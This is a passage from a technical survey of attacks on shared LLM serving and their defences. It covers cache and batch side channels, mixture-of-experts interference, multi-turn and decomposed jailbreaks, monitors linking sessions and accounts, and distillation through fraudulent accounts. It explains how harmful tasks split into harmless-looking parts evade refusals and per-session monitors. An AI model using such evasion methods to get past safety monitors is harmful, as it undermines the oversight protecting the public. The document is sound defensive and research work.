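The older attacks also made other users of two models wait more than ten seconds in this test, so continuous batching protects users only until memory runs out. The protection was weaker on SGLang, which reserves room for up to 4,096 tokens of future output when it admits a request. Long replies therefore use up its memory budget before the model has written them. On SGLang, LoopLLM delayed Gemma's first token by 267 seconds, while Fill and Squeeze delayed it by 212. For the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone was also slightly stronger than Fill and Squeeze.

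The attack failed on some other set-ups. With Llama 3.1 8B, other users waited 127 milliseconds during the attack and 144 without it, which Wang and colleagues attribute to that model's shorter replies and stricter length limit. An attack of fixed strength also failed when the researchers spread a model over eight GPUs, because the larger memory never filled. A large provider would presumably be more expensive to attack than the single GPU in the table. Busy periods help the attacker because other users' requests already fill part of the memory, which lowered the cost by about 40 percent in a simulation based on real traffic records.

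A scheduler that lets small requests go ahead of one that doesn't fit would remove most of the blocking in the queue. Requests already running would still slow each other down, and a steady stream of small requests could keep a large one waiting. Per-account limits also help, unless the attacker uses many accounts.

### Faults that let one customer stall others

Fill and Squeeze exploits a scheduler that works as its developers intended, but serving programs also have bugs. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched for these bugs automatically by varying the content and timing of many valid requests. They tested vLLM and SGLang on their own machines for eight hours each with a very small model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, ten of which the programs' developers have confirmed.

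One fault in vLLM let a single type of permitted request make other users wait 1,361 times as long for the first token and then stop their replies completely. The server stayed up and reported no error. In SGLang, certain requests that worked individually could crash the server when processed together. These results apply to particular versions of the software, since developers can repair such faults without redesigning the scheduler.

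One customer's errors can also affect others who share a gateway. LiteLLM, one of the open-source gateways in the cache audits, stops sending requests to a model server for a few seconds after that server returns certain errors. In version 1.99.0, this cooldown applied to every tenant. In *Cooldown Landmines*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed that a tenant could use up a server's request quota and thereby block other tenants from it, even after the quota had recovered. In one test, the gateway still refused a second tenant's requests nine seconds after the attacker had stopped, although the model answered requests sent to it directly.

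In another test, with no quota on the attacker's key, the attacker was active for about 1.5 percent of a 90-second period, yet the gateway refused 148 of the second tenant's 219 requests. A separate flaw made this easier because a request that the gateway had rejected at the attacker's own rate limit could start a cooldown without reaching the model server.

Many gateways send requests elsewhere when the first choice is unavailable. The second tenant may then get an answer from a different model, or have their data processed in a region that their own rules forbid. When Gao and colleagues gave each tenant a separate cooldown, unnecessary redirections after recovery fell from 54 out of 60 requests to none. However, each tenant then has to discover a real shortage for itself, so the gateway sends more requests to servers whose quota has run out. All these tests used self-hosted gateways and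 servers.

### Pushing other tenants' entries out of the cache

Separate cache namespaces stop one tenant from reusing another's stored results, but both tenants' results may still share memory. If the system makes room by deleting the least recently used entries, a tenant who keeps sending new long texts can displace entries that another tenant needs, even if nobody uses the new ones again. The second tenant's next request then misses the cache.

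Wang and Buyya (2026), in *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches*, measured this on vLLM. The victim repeatedly used four texts of 1,536 tokens, which together filled three quarters of a deliberately small cache. The attacker sent new texts quickly, sent them slowly, or sent each one twice to make it look useful. The table shows the average share of the victim's prompts that came from the cache:

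| Attacker's requests | Delete the least recently used | Fixed equal shares | PrefixShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts, sent quickly | 5.5% | 1.9% | 14.9% |
| New texts, sent slowly | 92.6% | 0% | 98.9% |
| Each text sent twice | 92.9% | 26.3% | 96.0% |

Without an attack, the share was 99.2 percent in the last two tests. Slow requests therefore did little damage under the usual policy, although the victim's 95th-percentile wait was 66 milliseconds, compared with 35 under PrefixShield.

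PrefixShield is the researchers' own defence. It counts the new blocks each tenant adds to the cache and compares the total with an allowance that refills over time. A tenant who exceeds the allowance can still add entries, but when memory runs short, the system deletes that tenant's entries first. Resending a text does not protect its entries from deletion until the tenant is back within the allowance.

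In the fast attack on the small cache, PrefixShield barely changed the victim's longest waits, because most of the prompts still missed the cache. With a cache eight times larger, PrefixShield raised the victim's share from 4.9 to 84.9 percent. The victim's texts were also larger in that test, and the attacker sent enough data to replace the whole cache more than five times.

Fixed shares did badly because half of the small cache could not hold the victim's four texts. They also waste memory when a tenant is idle. In a test with only one active tenant, fixed shares lowered that tenant's hit rate from 99 to 18 percent.

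The small cache held about 8,200 tokens, so displacing another user's entries took far less text than it would on a large service. A provider that keeps to a minimum storage time under load, such as Anthropic's five minutes, also can't delete an entry before that time is up to make room for another user's. The experiment shows how the replacement policies behave when space is scarce, but not how often one customer displaces another's entries in practice.

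### Changing an answer through the shared batch

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described two attacks on mixture-of-experts models. These models contain several subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. If an expert can accept only a limited number of tokens from a batch, one user's tokens can leave no room for another user's. The tokens that don't fit skip that expert, which can change the second user's reply.

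Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, tested this with the open model Mixtral. Its original version has no such limit and was not vulnerable, so they added one:

places per expert = C × experts per token × tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts

C sets the margin for uneven demand. At C = 1, the experts have just enough places if demand is spread equally among them. The batch contained eight prompts of 12 tokens, or 96 tokens, and each token used two of eight experts. With C at about 1.6, each expert had 38 places.

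The victim's prompt asked for 1 + 1. The attacker controlled the other seven prompts and changed them at random for up to 1,000 rounds, keeping the changes that made the right answer less likely. Eventually those prompts filled one expert and left no room for a token of the victim's prompt, and the most likely answer changed from "2" to "1". The two answers had been close before the attack, with a probability of 26 percent for "2" and about 20 percent for "1". The same seven prompts also caused an error in one of two other sums.

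The attack failed when C was 2 or more, and when the victim's prompt came first in the batch. Putting the prompts in random order also stopped it. The attack needed a tight limit and an attacker who could put their prompts in the victim's batch, decide the order and see the model's scores for the victim's answer. Hayes and colleagues call it a proof of concept in a toy setting and leave open whether it is a practical risk.

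*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses the same competition for places to read a prompt. It requires expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. Suppose an expert has one place left, and the next letter of the victim's secret is "e". If the attacker guesses "t", the letter with the higher score gets the place regardless of order. If the attacker guesses "e" after the same earlier text, the scores tie and the letter that comes first in the batch gets the place. The attacker sends the batch twice, reversing the order the second time, and a particular change in their own output confirms the guess.

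The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, letter by letter, with about 100 requests per letter. The researchers made this much easier than it would be in reality. They used only the first two layers of Mixtral, changed its routing, rounded some values to create ties, and allowed only 27 characters. The attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could have the victim's secret processed repeatedly. The attacker also had to work out which experts each token had used. Two layers of eight experts allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, and every further layer multiplies that number by 256. Yona and colleagues call the attack infeasible against real systems at present.

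Common open software does not seem to meet the conditions by default. Like Mixtral, the training program described in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) processes every token without a limit unless the developer sets one. This is only indirect evidence about commercial services, since companies with closed models rarely publish how they route tokens.

Newer ways to save computation could bring the dependence back. *XShare* (2026) proposes adding up the expert scores for all the tokens in a batch, selecting the most useful experts for the batch, and routing each token only among those. One user's text could then affect which experts are available for another's. A service that adopted this method would need to check whether a customer could exploit that effect.

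### Changing an answer through stored results

A fault in the KV cache can affect other users more directly than competition for experts. In one bug that Zhao and colleagues found, a request mistakenly reused another request's stored results. Some replies contained a wrong value copied from the other request, while others had much longer reasoning or never finished. The developers confirmed all seven faults that the researchers classed as corrupted data or failed isolation. These tests, too, ran on the researchers' own servers.

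Some caches reuse a document's stored results wherever the document appears in a prompt. Those results depend on the text that came before the document when the service first processed it, and that text may have come from another user. *HijackKV* (2026) describes how an attacker can use such a cache to control another user's output, even though that user's prompt contains no malicious text. Exact prefix caching does not have this weakness.

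### Small changes that nobody controls

Replies can also vary with the size of the batch even without an attack, a limit on experts or a bug. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) explains that GPUs may split up a calculation differently when the batch changes, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers. The text usually stays the same, but if two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

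These changes are rare. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) compared replies to the same prompts at different batch sizes. The automatic scores changed for 0.51 percent of the safety tests, which include tests of whether a model refuses a request, and for 0.14 percent of the ability tests. These figures are probably too high, because when the researchers read 63 apparent changes, only 17 were real. The rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change.

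Some evidence suggests that the same effect occurs on a commercial service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of replies from OpenAI's API still differed occasionally, at a small number of token positions, when the setting for random choices was held fixed. The paper names varying batch sizes as the most common source of such noise, but an outsider can't tell whether a particular difference came from the batch or from something else, such as another type of GPU.

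An attacker could make batches larger by sending more requests, but has no known way to choose whose reply changes or what it becomes. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) attributes the effect to the arithmetic alone and notes that nothing from one request enters another. vLLM has a mode that keeps results the same for every batch size, but it is slower. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the slowdown is large enough that operators mostly use such modes for debugging and verification.

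## Requests spread over turns, sessions and accounts

An attacker can also exploit how requests are divided and ordered, without measuring any delays. A model that refuses a harmful request may answer it when it is split into a series of smaller ones. Providers try to prevent this by training models to refuse and by running monitors, separate programs that read requests or replies and block those that look harmful. Both safeguards work best when the harmful purpose is visible in a single message.

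### Several turns instead of one

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues reported a 70 percent success rate for people who tried to jailbreak a model over several turns (cited in *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman, 2026). Multi-turn attacks still succeed more often than single-turn attacks in recent tests. *TRACE* (2026) reports that, on three small open models, seven multi-turn attacks succeeded 25 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 to 19.5 percent for two single-turn attacks.

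Those figures probably exaggerate the effect of extra turns. The multi-turn attacks used different methods from the single-turn ones, and most adapted to the target's replies. An attack also counted as successful if any turn succeeded, so longer conversations had more chances. *MultiBreak* (2026) made a closer comparison by using the same harmful aims for single-turn and multi-turn prompts, and also found that success rose with the number of turns. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that measured success depends heavily on where the judge sets the threshold between partial and full success, so percentages from different papers are hard to compare.

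Isak and Dressman divided two harmful tasks, one involving phishing and the other an incendiary device, into parts and varied only how they delivered them. They gave the parts to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in one message, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. The average success rate was 18.7 percent with one message, 26 percent over several turns, and 37.4 percent across separate sessions. Each figure covers 360 runs, and a run succeeded if it earned at least half the points on a checklist.

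Refusals also became a smaller share of the failures, which supports the explanation that the models were less able to recognise the purpose. But dividing the task made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, and two tasks are too few to give a general rate. The scoring was also flawed, because in about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs the judge gave credit for leaving a "demo" label off the phishing page and email, although the model never produced either one. These two points out of eight could not make a run successful on their own, but they made it easier for other runs to reach half.

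### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking parts

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether dividing a task gives an attacker real help. They needed questions that weak models could not answer and safety-trained models would refuse. Of 4,800 computer-generated candidates, only 50 biology questions passed their filters, along with some on cybersecurity.

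The simulated attacker used a weak model without safeguards to split each question into parts and combine the answers, and a strong model to answer the parts. The table shows the percentage of the 50 multiple-choice questions answered correctly. Refusals count as wrong, so a model can score below random guessing.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of three single-turn jailbreaks | Multi-turn jailbreak | Divided question |
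|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 13.0 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 20.7 | 46.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 82.0 |

Dividing the question helped most with GPT-5, which refused nearly everything else. It did no better than a jailbreak on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions anyway. The multi-turn jailbreak did worse than the best single-turn one on all four models, so extra turns alone do not help. Dividing harmless questions lowered accuracy, which suggests the method works by avoiding refusals rather than by giving the model more time to think. However, the test measured knowledge, and answering a multiple-choice question correctly shows much less ability than carrying out a dangerous project.

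*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets, and their software split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

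### Monitors that read the whole sequence

A monitor that reads one prompt at a time gets little evidence of an attack spread over several. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured the AUC of Llama Guard 3, an open model for detecting harmful text. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of divided questions. Training the model on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

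The researchers then had a monitor judge users instead of individual prompts. When it read only a user's latest prompts, an attacker could evade it by adding enough harmless questions that the suspicious prompts were no longer included. They therefore kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a model read them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the much smaller Llama Guard. It required one extra model call per query. An attacker who added many harmless questions could still greatly increase the number of false alarms.

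More recent monitors do better when all the parts are in one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 agent transcripts and tested 17 monitor set-ups in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. The set-ups that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on divided tasks.

That score does not depend on when the monitor raises the alarm. In one transcript, the agent commits to a harmful step at message 25 and completes the attacker's goal at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt a user who had done nothing harmful, and one at message 71 would be too late. When Pramod and colleagues counted only alarms between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, all the monitors did poorly on divided tasks. The transcripts may also be easier or harder than real ones, because one model wrote both the agent's messages and the simulated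 tool results.

Reading the whole sequence can take a lot of computation. A monitor that rereads the conversation after every new message will have read 70 × 71 ÷ 2 = 2,485 messages by the end of a 70-message conversation. Prefix caching can avoid much of the repeated computation.

### Parts in separate sessions

If each part arrives in a new session, a monitor that reads one session at a time never sees them together. Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 cases, which mixed attacks with real chatbot conversations and failed attack attempts:

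| What the detector uses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| The user's 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| A running checklist for each user (Magnet) | about 95% | 75.0% |

Magnet uses expert-written lists of the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a model checks which components the session's replies supplied, and the program adds them to the user's record. If one session supplies component 1 and a later one supplies component 3, the record shows both, however many harmless sessions came between. The program raises an alarm when the record covers enough of any list.

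Linking a user's sessions clearly helped, but the test does not show which method of linking is better. If half the cases were attacks, the three-point difference in recall between the last two detectors is about five attacks. The second detector's recall fell from 59 to about 44 percent when the researchers copied one session's messages 20 times or more, presumably because the copies filled all 20 places, while Magnet's recall stayed between 62 and 73 percent.

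Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken into components. Its records also never shrink, so a web developer who has asked for many login forms and email templates over the years might eventually resemble a phisher. The chatbot conversations in the test provide little information about such long-term professional users.

### Parts in separate accounts

Per-user records fail if the attacker opens a new account for each part of the attack. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built such an attack to measure the problem. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, planned how to solve difficult security exercises and gave GPT-5.2 agents narrow tasks without telling them the overall goal. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone, but 37 to 40 percent with this help. With a modest false-alarm rate, a standard monitor caught nearly all attacks that kept the parts in one conversation,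 but only 20 percent of those that spread them out.

Their defence looks for similar requests across all accounts. A standard monitor scores how suspicious each request is, and a program places it in a cluster of requests with similar meanings. When a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model examines the most suspicious ones together to determine whether they belong to one attack. Comparing a request with a limited number of clusters takes little computation, so the defence added almost no delay to about 99 percent of traffic.

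In the main test, an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Recall, standard monitor | Recall, monitor across accounts | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% | 81.1–87.2% | 2.7% (standard), 2.4–3.1% (across accounts) |
| 100 | 55% | 65.8% | 1.5% for both |

The improvement is moderate, and the false alarms would be a serious problem on a large service. With a million harmless conversations a day, a false alarm rate of 1.5 percent would cause 15,000 wrongful refusals daily. Both monitors also caught fewer attacks as the share of harmless traffic grew, and on most services harmful conversations would be much rarer than one in a hundred.

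Six testers spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that changing the vocabulary could spread an attack over several clusters and delay the review, so the researchers compared each request with several clusters. The monitor also caught jailbreaks it had not been designed to detect, because the testers reused variations of the same prompt under different accounts.

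Khilar (2026) warns in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that pooling all users' requests in this kind of monitor can open side channels. For example, if only requests in a suspicious cluster wait for the second review, an attacker might infer from a longer delay that someone else has sent similar requests.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The best-documented use of many accounts is distillation, which means training one model on another's replies. Companies often distill their own models, but most providers forbid competitors from doing so. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over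 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes much larger campaigns, attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. For parts of four campaigns, the report gives enough detail to estimate how busy each account was. The estimate for Zhipu assumes that the exchange and account counts cover the same ten days.

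| Campaign | Exchanges | Days | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | 1 | more than 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 10 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 | 20 | more than 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | almost 300,000 | 10 | 5,380 | about 6 |

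A monitor that looks for unusually busy accounts might flag the first two campaigns, but six requests a day is ordinary use. All four averages are also far below a limit of thousands of requests a minute. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude and showed them the answers as if they came from its Kimi model. This traffic was especially hard to distinguish from normal traffic because it consisted of real people's questions. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from intermediaries. The provider can't detect such a purchase in its traffic, but SenseTime also used Claude directly to write its distillation software and to run and monitor training.

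These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and its reports do not include the traffic that would let outsiders check them. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar claim in February, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions to collect replies. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about such campaigns. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the warning names six Chinese companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's reports. It is unclear how much the agencies relied on information from the companies making the accusations.

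### Timing and repetition as evidence for the provider

Anthropic relied partly on timing to connect the accounts. Its February report describes synchronised traffic from DeepSeek's accounts, with identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Anthropic took these as signs of load balancing, in which one program distributes waiting jobs among many accounts. Accounts under such a program tend to start and stop together, and when one becomes unavailable, others take over its work. Anthropic saw something similar when it banned one of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts and the traffic quickly moved to the second.

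Timing also helped identify who was behind a campaign. Anthropic compared the timing of the MiniMax traffic with MiniMax's public product plans, and saw nearly half of the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Timing is weak evidence on its own, because many honest customers also switch quickly to new models and unrelated companies often schedule automated jobs for the same time of night. Anthropic combined it with network addresses, request metadata and information from other companies, but gives no error rate for links based on timing.

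Repeated text can also suggest that accounts are linked. To make Claude write out its reasoning, Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request. Khilar writes that Anthropic linked the accounts through this fixed prompt, but Anthropic's September report describes the prompt without making that claim.

Khilar tested how well a provider could find such groups from the content of their requests alone, if the attacker had hidden all shared payments and addresses. The detector summarises the topics of each account's requests and looks for accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same direction. Ordinary users coordinate too, for example when a class has the same homework, so the detector raises an alarm only if a group is more closely coordinated than nearly all groups in past weeks.

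Khilar added 50 simulated attack accounts to real chatbot traffic and fixed the method before testing it on 17 new weeks. The table gives the results for the most robust detector:

| Requests from the group | Weeks with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Questions from a mathematics dataset | 100% |
| Half dataset questions, half real users' prompts | 50–96% |
| Only real users' prompts, with more mathematics than usual | up to 4% |
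| Dataset questions, after a slow increase over earlier weeks | 32% |
| A harmless test of the model's mathematics from ten accounts | 100% |

The last row shows that the detector detects coordination rather than copying, so someone has to investigate every alarm. The slow increase worked because the detector had learned to treat the early attack traffic as normal. False alarms occurred in up to 1.9 percent of the test windows, but these windows came from only a few weeks. Khilar calculates that even with no false alarms in 24 weeks, the true rate could still be about 12 percent.

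The attack accounts also made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in each test. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 attack accounts would be 0.05 percent, and Khilar found no usable detector at 2.5 percent or below. A small model trained on the undetected campaigns improved in mathematics at most 42 percent as much as one trained on an easily detected campaign. Forwarding real customers' requests, as Moonshot allegedly did, may avoid this loss, but Khilar did not test it.

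Khilar also proposes a separate test that uses timing, which the detector did not. The provider slows a suspicious group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and checks whether other accounts become busier at those times. Because the periods are random, an attacker cannot prepare for them, and ordinary changes in traffic should not match them. In simulations, the test took twelve weeks and caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, but it also flagged 82 to 98 percent of honest teams whose software switched accounts automatically.

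### Reports of timing attacks in use

Public accounts of timing attacks on language model services mostly describe research. Microsoft presents Whisper Leak, its attack on encrypted chat traffic, as the latest in a series of research results. SecurityWeek's *‘Whisper Leak’ LLM Side-Channel Attack Infers User Prompt Topics* describes a risk to people under surveillance but does not identify a victim. Timing attacks are not among the seven kinds of harm in Anthropic's September report, which range from cyber operations to distillation.

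This is only weak evidence that nobody uses them. A provider's threat reports would not reveal a network observer, and a single cache probe looks like an ordinary request. Some attackers already have suitable network access. Anthropic describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that broke into at least three companies running Wi-Fi for hotel guests. The group used this access to redirect guests' traffic and offer them malware, but Anthropic does not mention attempts to analyse the guests' chatbot traffic.

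## Trials of cache isolation and delayed responses

An attacker can learn another customer's prompt from a shared cache only by matching a stored entry and noticing the match. Separate caches prevent the match, while selective sharing prevents it only for text that looks private or that several users have already reused. Delayed replies allow the match but hide its effect on timing. A fourth proposal addresses gateways, where separation can fail because one step on the way to the model drops the customer's identity.

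### A separate namespace for each customer

The simplest way to separate customers is to include their identity in the fingerprints that the cache uses to find stored text. In vLLM, each block's fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing the first changes them all. Addagada gives this construction:

salt = keyed hash(secret, customer)

fingerprint 1 = hash(salt, tokens in block 1)

fingerprint 2 = hash(fingerprint 1, tokens in block 2)

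Only the service knows the secret, so customers can't compute each other's salts. If a clinic and an attacker both send "translate the following letter into plain modern french", their first blocks have different fingerprints, which makes the fingerprints of all later blocks differ too. The attacker gets a cache miss even with a perfect guess. Unlike larger blocks, a salt also stops someone from confirming that another customer sent a text they already have.

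vLLM offers this as an optional field in each request, the cache salt. Pennas and colleagues write that its developers introduced the field after the disclosure of the timing leak as a registered vulnerability, CVE-2025-46570. The service has to set the value itself. When Sun and colleagues let gateway customers choose their own labels, two customers with the same label could read each other's entries again.

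Salting does not work for a semantic cache, because adding different salts to two questions doesn't make them less similar in meaning. The operator has to give each customer a separate index of stored questions instead.

Addagada tested the salt only in a simulation, where the attacks never succeeded because the simulation assumes that salted entries cannot match. The simulation is more informative about a weaker measure, clearing the cache at the end of each session, which still let two attacks succeed in 19.5 and 9.8 percent of trials. Yan and Zhang tested separate caches on a real server, where three published attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time.

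Computing the salt takes about a millionth of a second. The delay comes mainly from processing the same text again for each customer, and it depends heavily on the workload. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* measured a delay of 2 to 9 percent for a 13-billion-parameter model, compared with up to 39 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier. In one collection of long chats, the reuse rate was 31 percent within a single user's requests and 9 percent between users, so separation would keep most of the reuse. Separation would eliminate all reuse in a collection of short tasks, where the rate was zero within a single user's requests and 63 percent between users.

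### Sharing only text that looks harmless

The same paper presents SafeKV, which tries to recover some of this lost reuse. SafeKV treats every new entry as private to the user who created it and shares it only after a check for sensitive content.

The check has up to three stages. Fixed rules detect patterns such as email addresses and card numbers. A small language model then screens for less obvious personal information, and if its result is uncertain, the main model rereads the text with the recent conversation. The check runs in the background, so it doesn't delay the reply, but other users can't reuse the text until the check finishes.

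On prompts containing personal details in four languages, SafeKV's rules alone were 37 to 39 percent accurate and its small model about 97 percent. On longer prompts that were sensitive only in context, the small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50 percent, while DeepSeek-R1, as the main model, was more than 90 percent accurate. But the main model checks only prompts that the small model classifies with low confidence, so a sensitive prompt that the small model labels safe with high confidence enters the shared cache. Pennas and colleagues give "I work in the only bakery in the city" as an example of text that SafeKV's checks can miss.

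SafeKV therefore also monitors how users reuse each shared entry:

reuse diversity = different users ÷ cache hits

If one attacker hits an entry 50 times, the ratio of accounts to hits is 0.02, and SafeKV makes the entry private again. In a test, this left the attacker no better than chance at telling hits from misses. Making the entry private comes too late against someone who only wants to confirm a known text, because one hit is enough. An attacker with 50 accounts could also make one hit from each, which gives a ratio of 1. It is unclear whether SafeKV would react, because the paper describes the trigger as a low ratio in one passage and a high ratio in another.

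The paper reports that, on average, the attacker could not reliably distinguish cache hits from misses in more than 94 percent of test periods. In multi-turn chats with Qwen3-235B, separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 50 percent compared with full sharing, while SafeKV lengthened it by 12 percent. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 118 and 34 percent.

### Restricting reuse after a second user

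CacheSolidarity, the system by Pennas and colleagues, ignores the meaning of the text. It records who created each entry and flags the entry when a second user reuses it. Other users can still reuse the flagged entry, but they can't continue from it into text that someone else stored. Suppose a template fills one block and a patient's name fills the next:

| Order | User | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
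| 1 | Victim | Template + Anna Berg | Stores both blocks |
| 2 | Attacker | Template + Carla Diaz | Hit on the template, which the system now flags |
| 3 | Attacker | Template + Anna Berg | Hit on the template only |

The attacker learns nothing from the correct guess in the third row because it came second. If the attacker had tried Anna Berg first, both blocks would have matched. Changing accounts doesn't give the attacker another chance, because the flag applies to everyone except the owner of the next entry.

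The system also can't protect a secret in the first block, because there is no earlier entry to flag. Pennas and colleagues estimated how often these two gaps matter by masking personal details in four collections of real prompts and having a language model guess them. On average, the model guessed 3.2 percent of the secrets on the first try, and 0.6 percent of prompts had a secret in the first block. That leaves about 96 percent protected in these simulated attacks, compared with 97 percent for SafeKV.

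The 3.2 percent figure does not apply to an attacker who already has the text. If a contract begins with wording that nobody else has sent, none of its entries is flagged, and the attacker's first request can confirm the whole document. A common template offers more protection because other users have probably triggered the flag already.

The performance tests used a modified vLLM server and ten users who each sent 100 requests. Compared with separate caches, CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70 percent more reuse and up to 30 percent lower delays. It also did better than SafeKV in most tests, but Pennas and colleagues had to rebuild SafeKV because its code wasn't public. In all but one of the model comparisons, SafeKV's small model shared a GPU with the main model. SafeKV came much closer to CacheSolidarity when the small model had its own GPU.

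CacheSolidarity can turn its protection off when the server is so busy that hits and misses take about the same time. This is sensible if attackers can only use timing, but if the service reports cached token counts, they could still identify every hit from those.

### Delaying the whole reply

Yan and Zhang's Mirage leaves all text in the shared cache. A program in front of the model counts the different continuations that follow a sensitive prefix and delays replies when there are too many. Yan and Zhang's lower bound on probes is meant to justify this counting. An operator can treat a whole service as sensitive or use a detector to exempt public text.

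Each new continuation adds one point to a score, and old points fade by 0.5 percent a second:

new score = old score × 0.995^(seconds since the last request) + 1

With the default settings, Mirage delays replies when the score is above 1. Exact repeats don't add to the score. The first continuation brings it to exactly 1, so the reply arrives at normal speed. A second continuation ten seconds later brings it to 1.95, which triggers the delay.

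According to the formula, the second continuation triggers a delay even after a long pause, because the old points never fade completely. A doctor who asks two different questions about the same patient record might therefore wait longer for the second answer. Yan and Zhang's main comparison of ordinary and attack traffic measured the ordinary user's wait for only one query.

Mirage sets the delay by estimating from recent traffic how long a cache miss would take for a prompt of the same length. It targets the slow end of that range, the 97th percentile plus a margin. A version with shorter average delays, taken from the full range of miss times, left some hits faster than real misses. A classifier could separate hits from misses with a score of 0.67 (0.5 is chance) for that version, compared with 0.53 for the default.

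Delaying only the first token would give the delay away. In one test, a hit took about 150 milliseconds and Mirage delayed it to 418. If the model generates a token every 20 milliseconds, the recipient would see these arrival times, in milliseconds:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit without a delay | 150 | 170 | 190 | 210 |
| Delay on the first token only | 418 | 418 | 418 | 418 |
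| Delay on the whole reply | 418 | 438 | 458 | 478 |

In the second row, the model has already generated 13 more tokens by the time the first one is sent, and they all arrive in a burst, which doesn't happen with a real cache miss. Mirage instead adds the same delay to every token, so the gaps between tokens don't change. It also randomizes the order of simultaneous replies, which blocks the attack based on reply order.

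### Mirage's results and its adaptive attacker

Yan and Zhang tested Mirage on SGLang with 500 artificial medical and other confidential prompts. One attack used response times to find a token among 467 candidates, and another to find a name and a medical condition among 250,000 combinations. The third used the order of replies to find a token among up to 10,000 candidates. The table gives success rates without a defence and with Mirage:

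| Model | Token from timing | Name and condition from timing | Token from reply order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.4% → 0.2% | 59.4% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.4% → 0% | 34.2% → 0.4% | 81.8% → 0% |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 6.2% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 67.6% → 0% |

These tests favoured the attacker because the server processed one request at a time and matched single tokens. Mirage also remained effective in a smaller test with batches of 16 requests.

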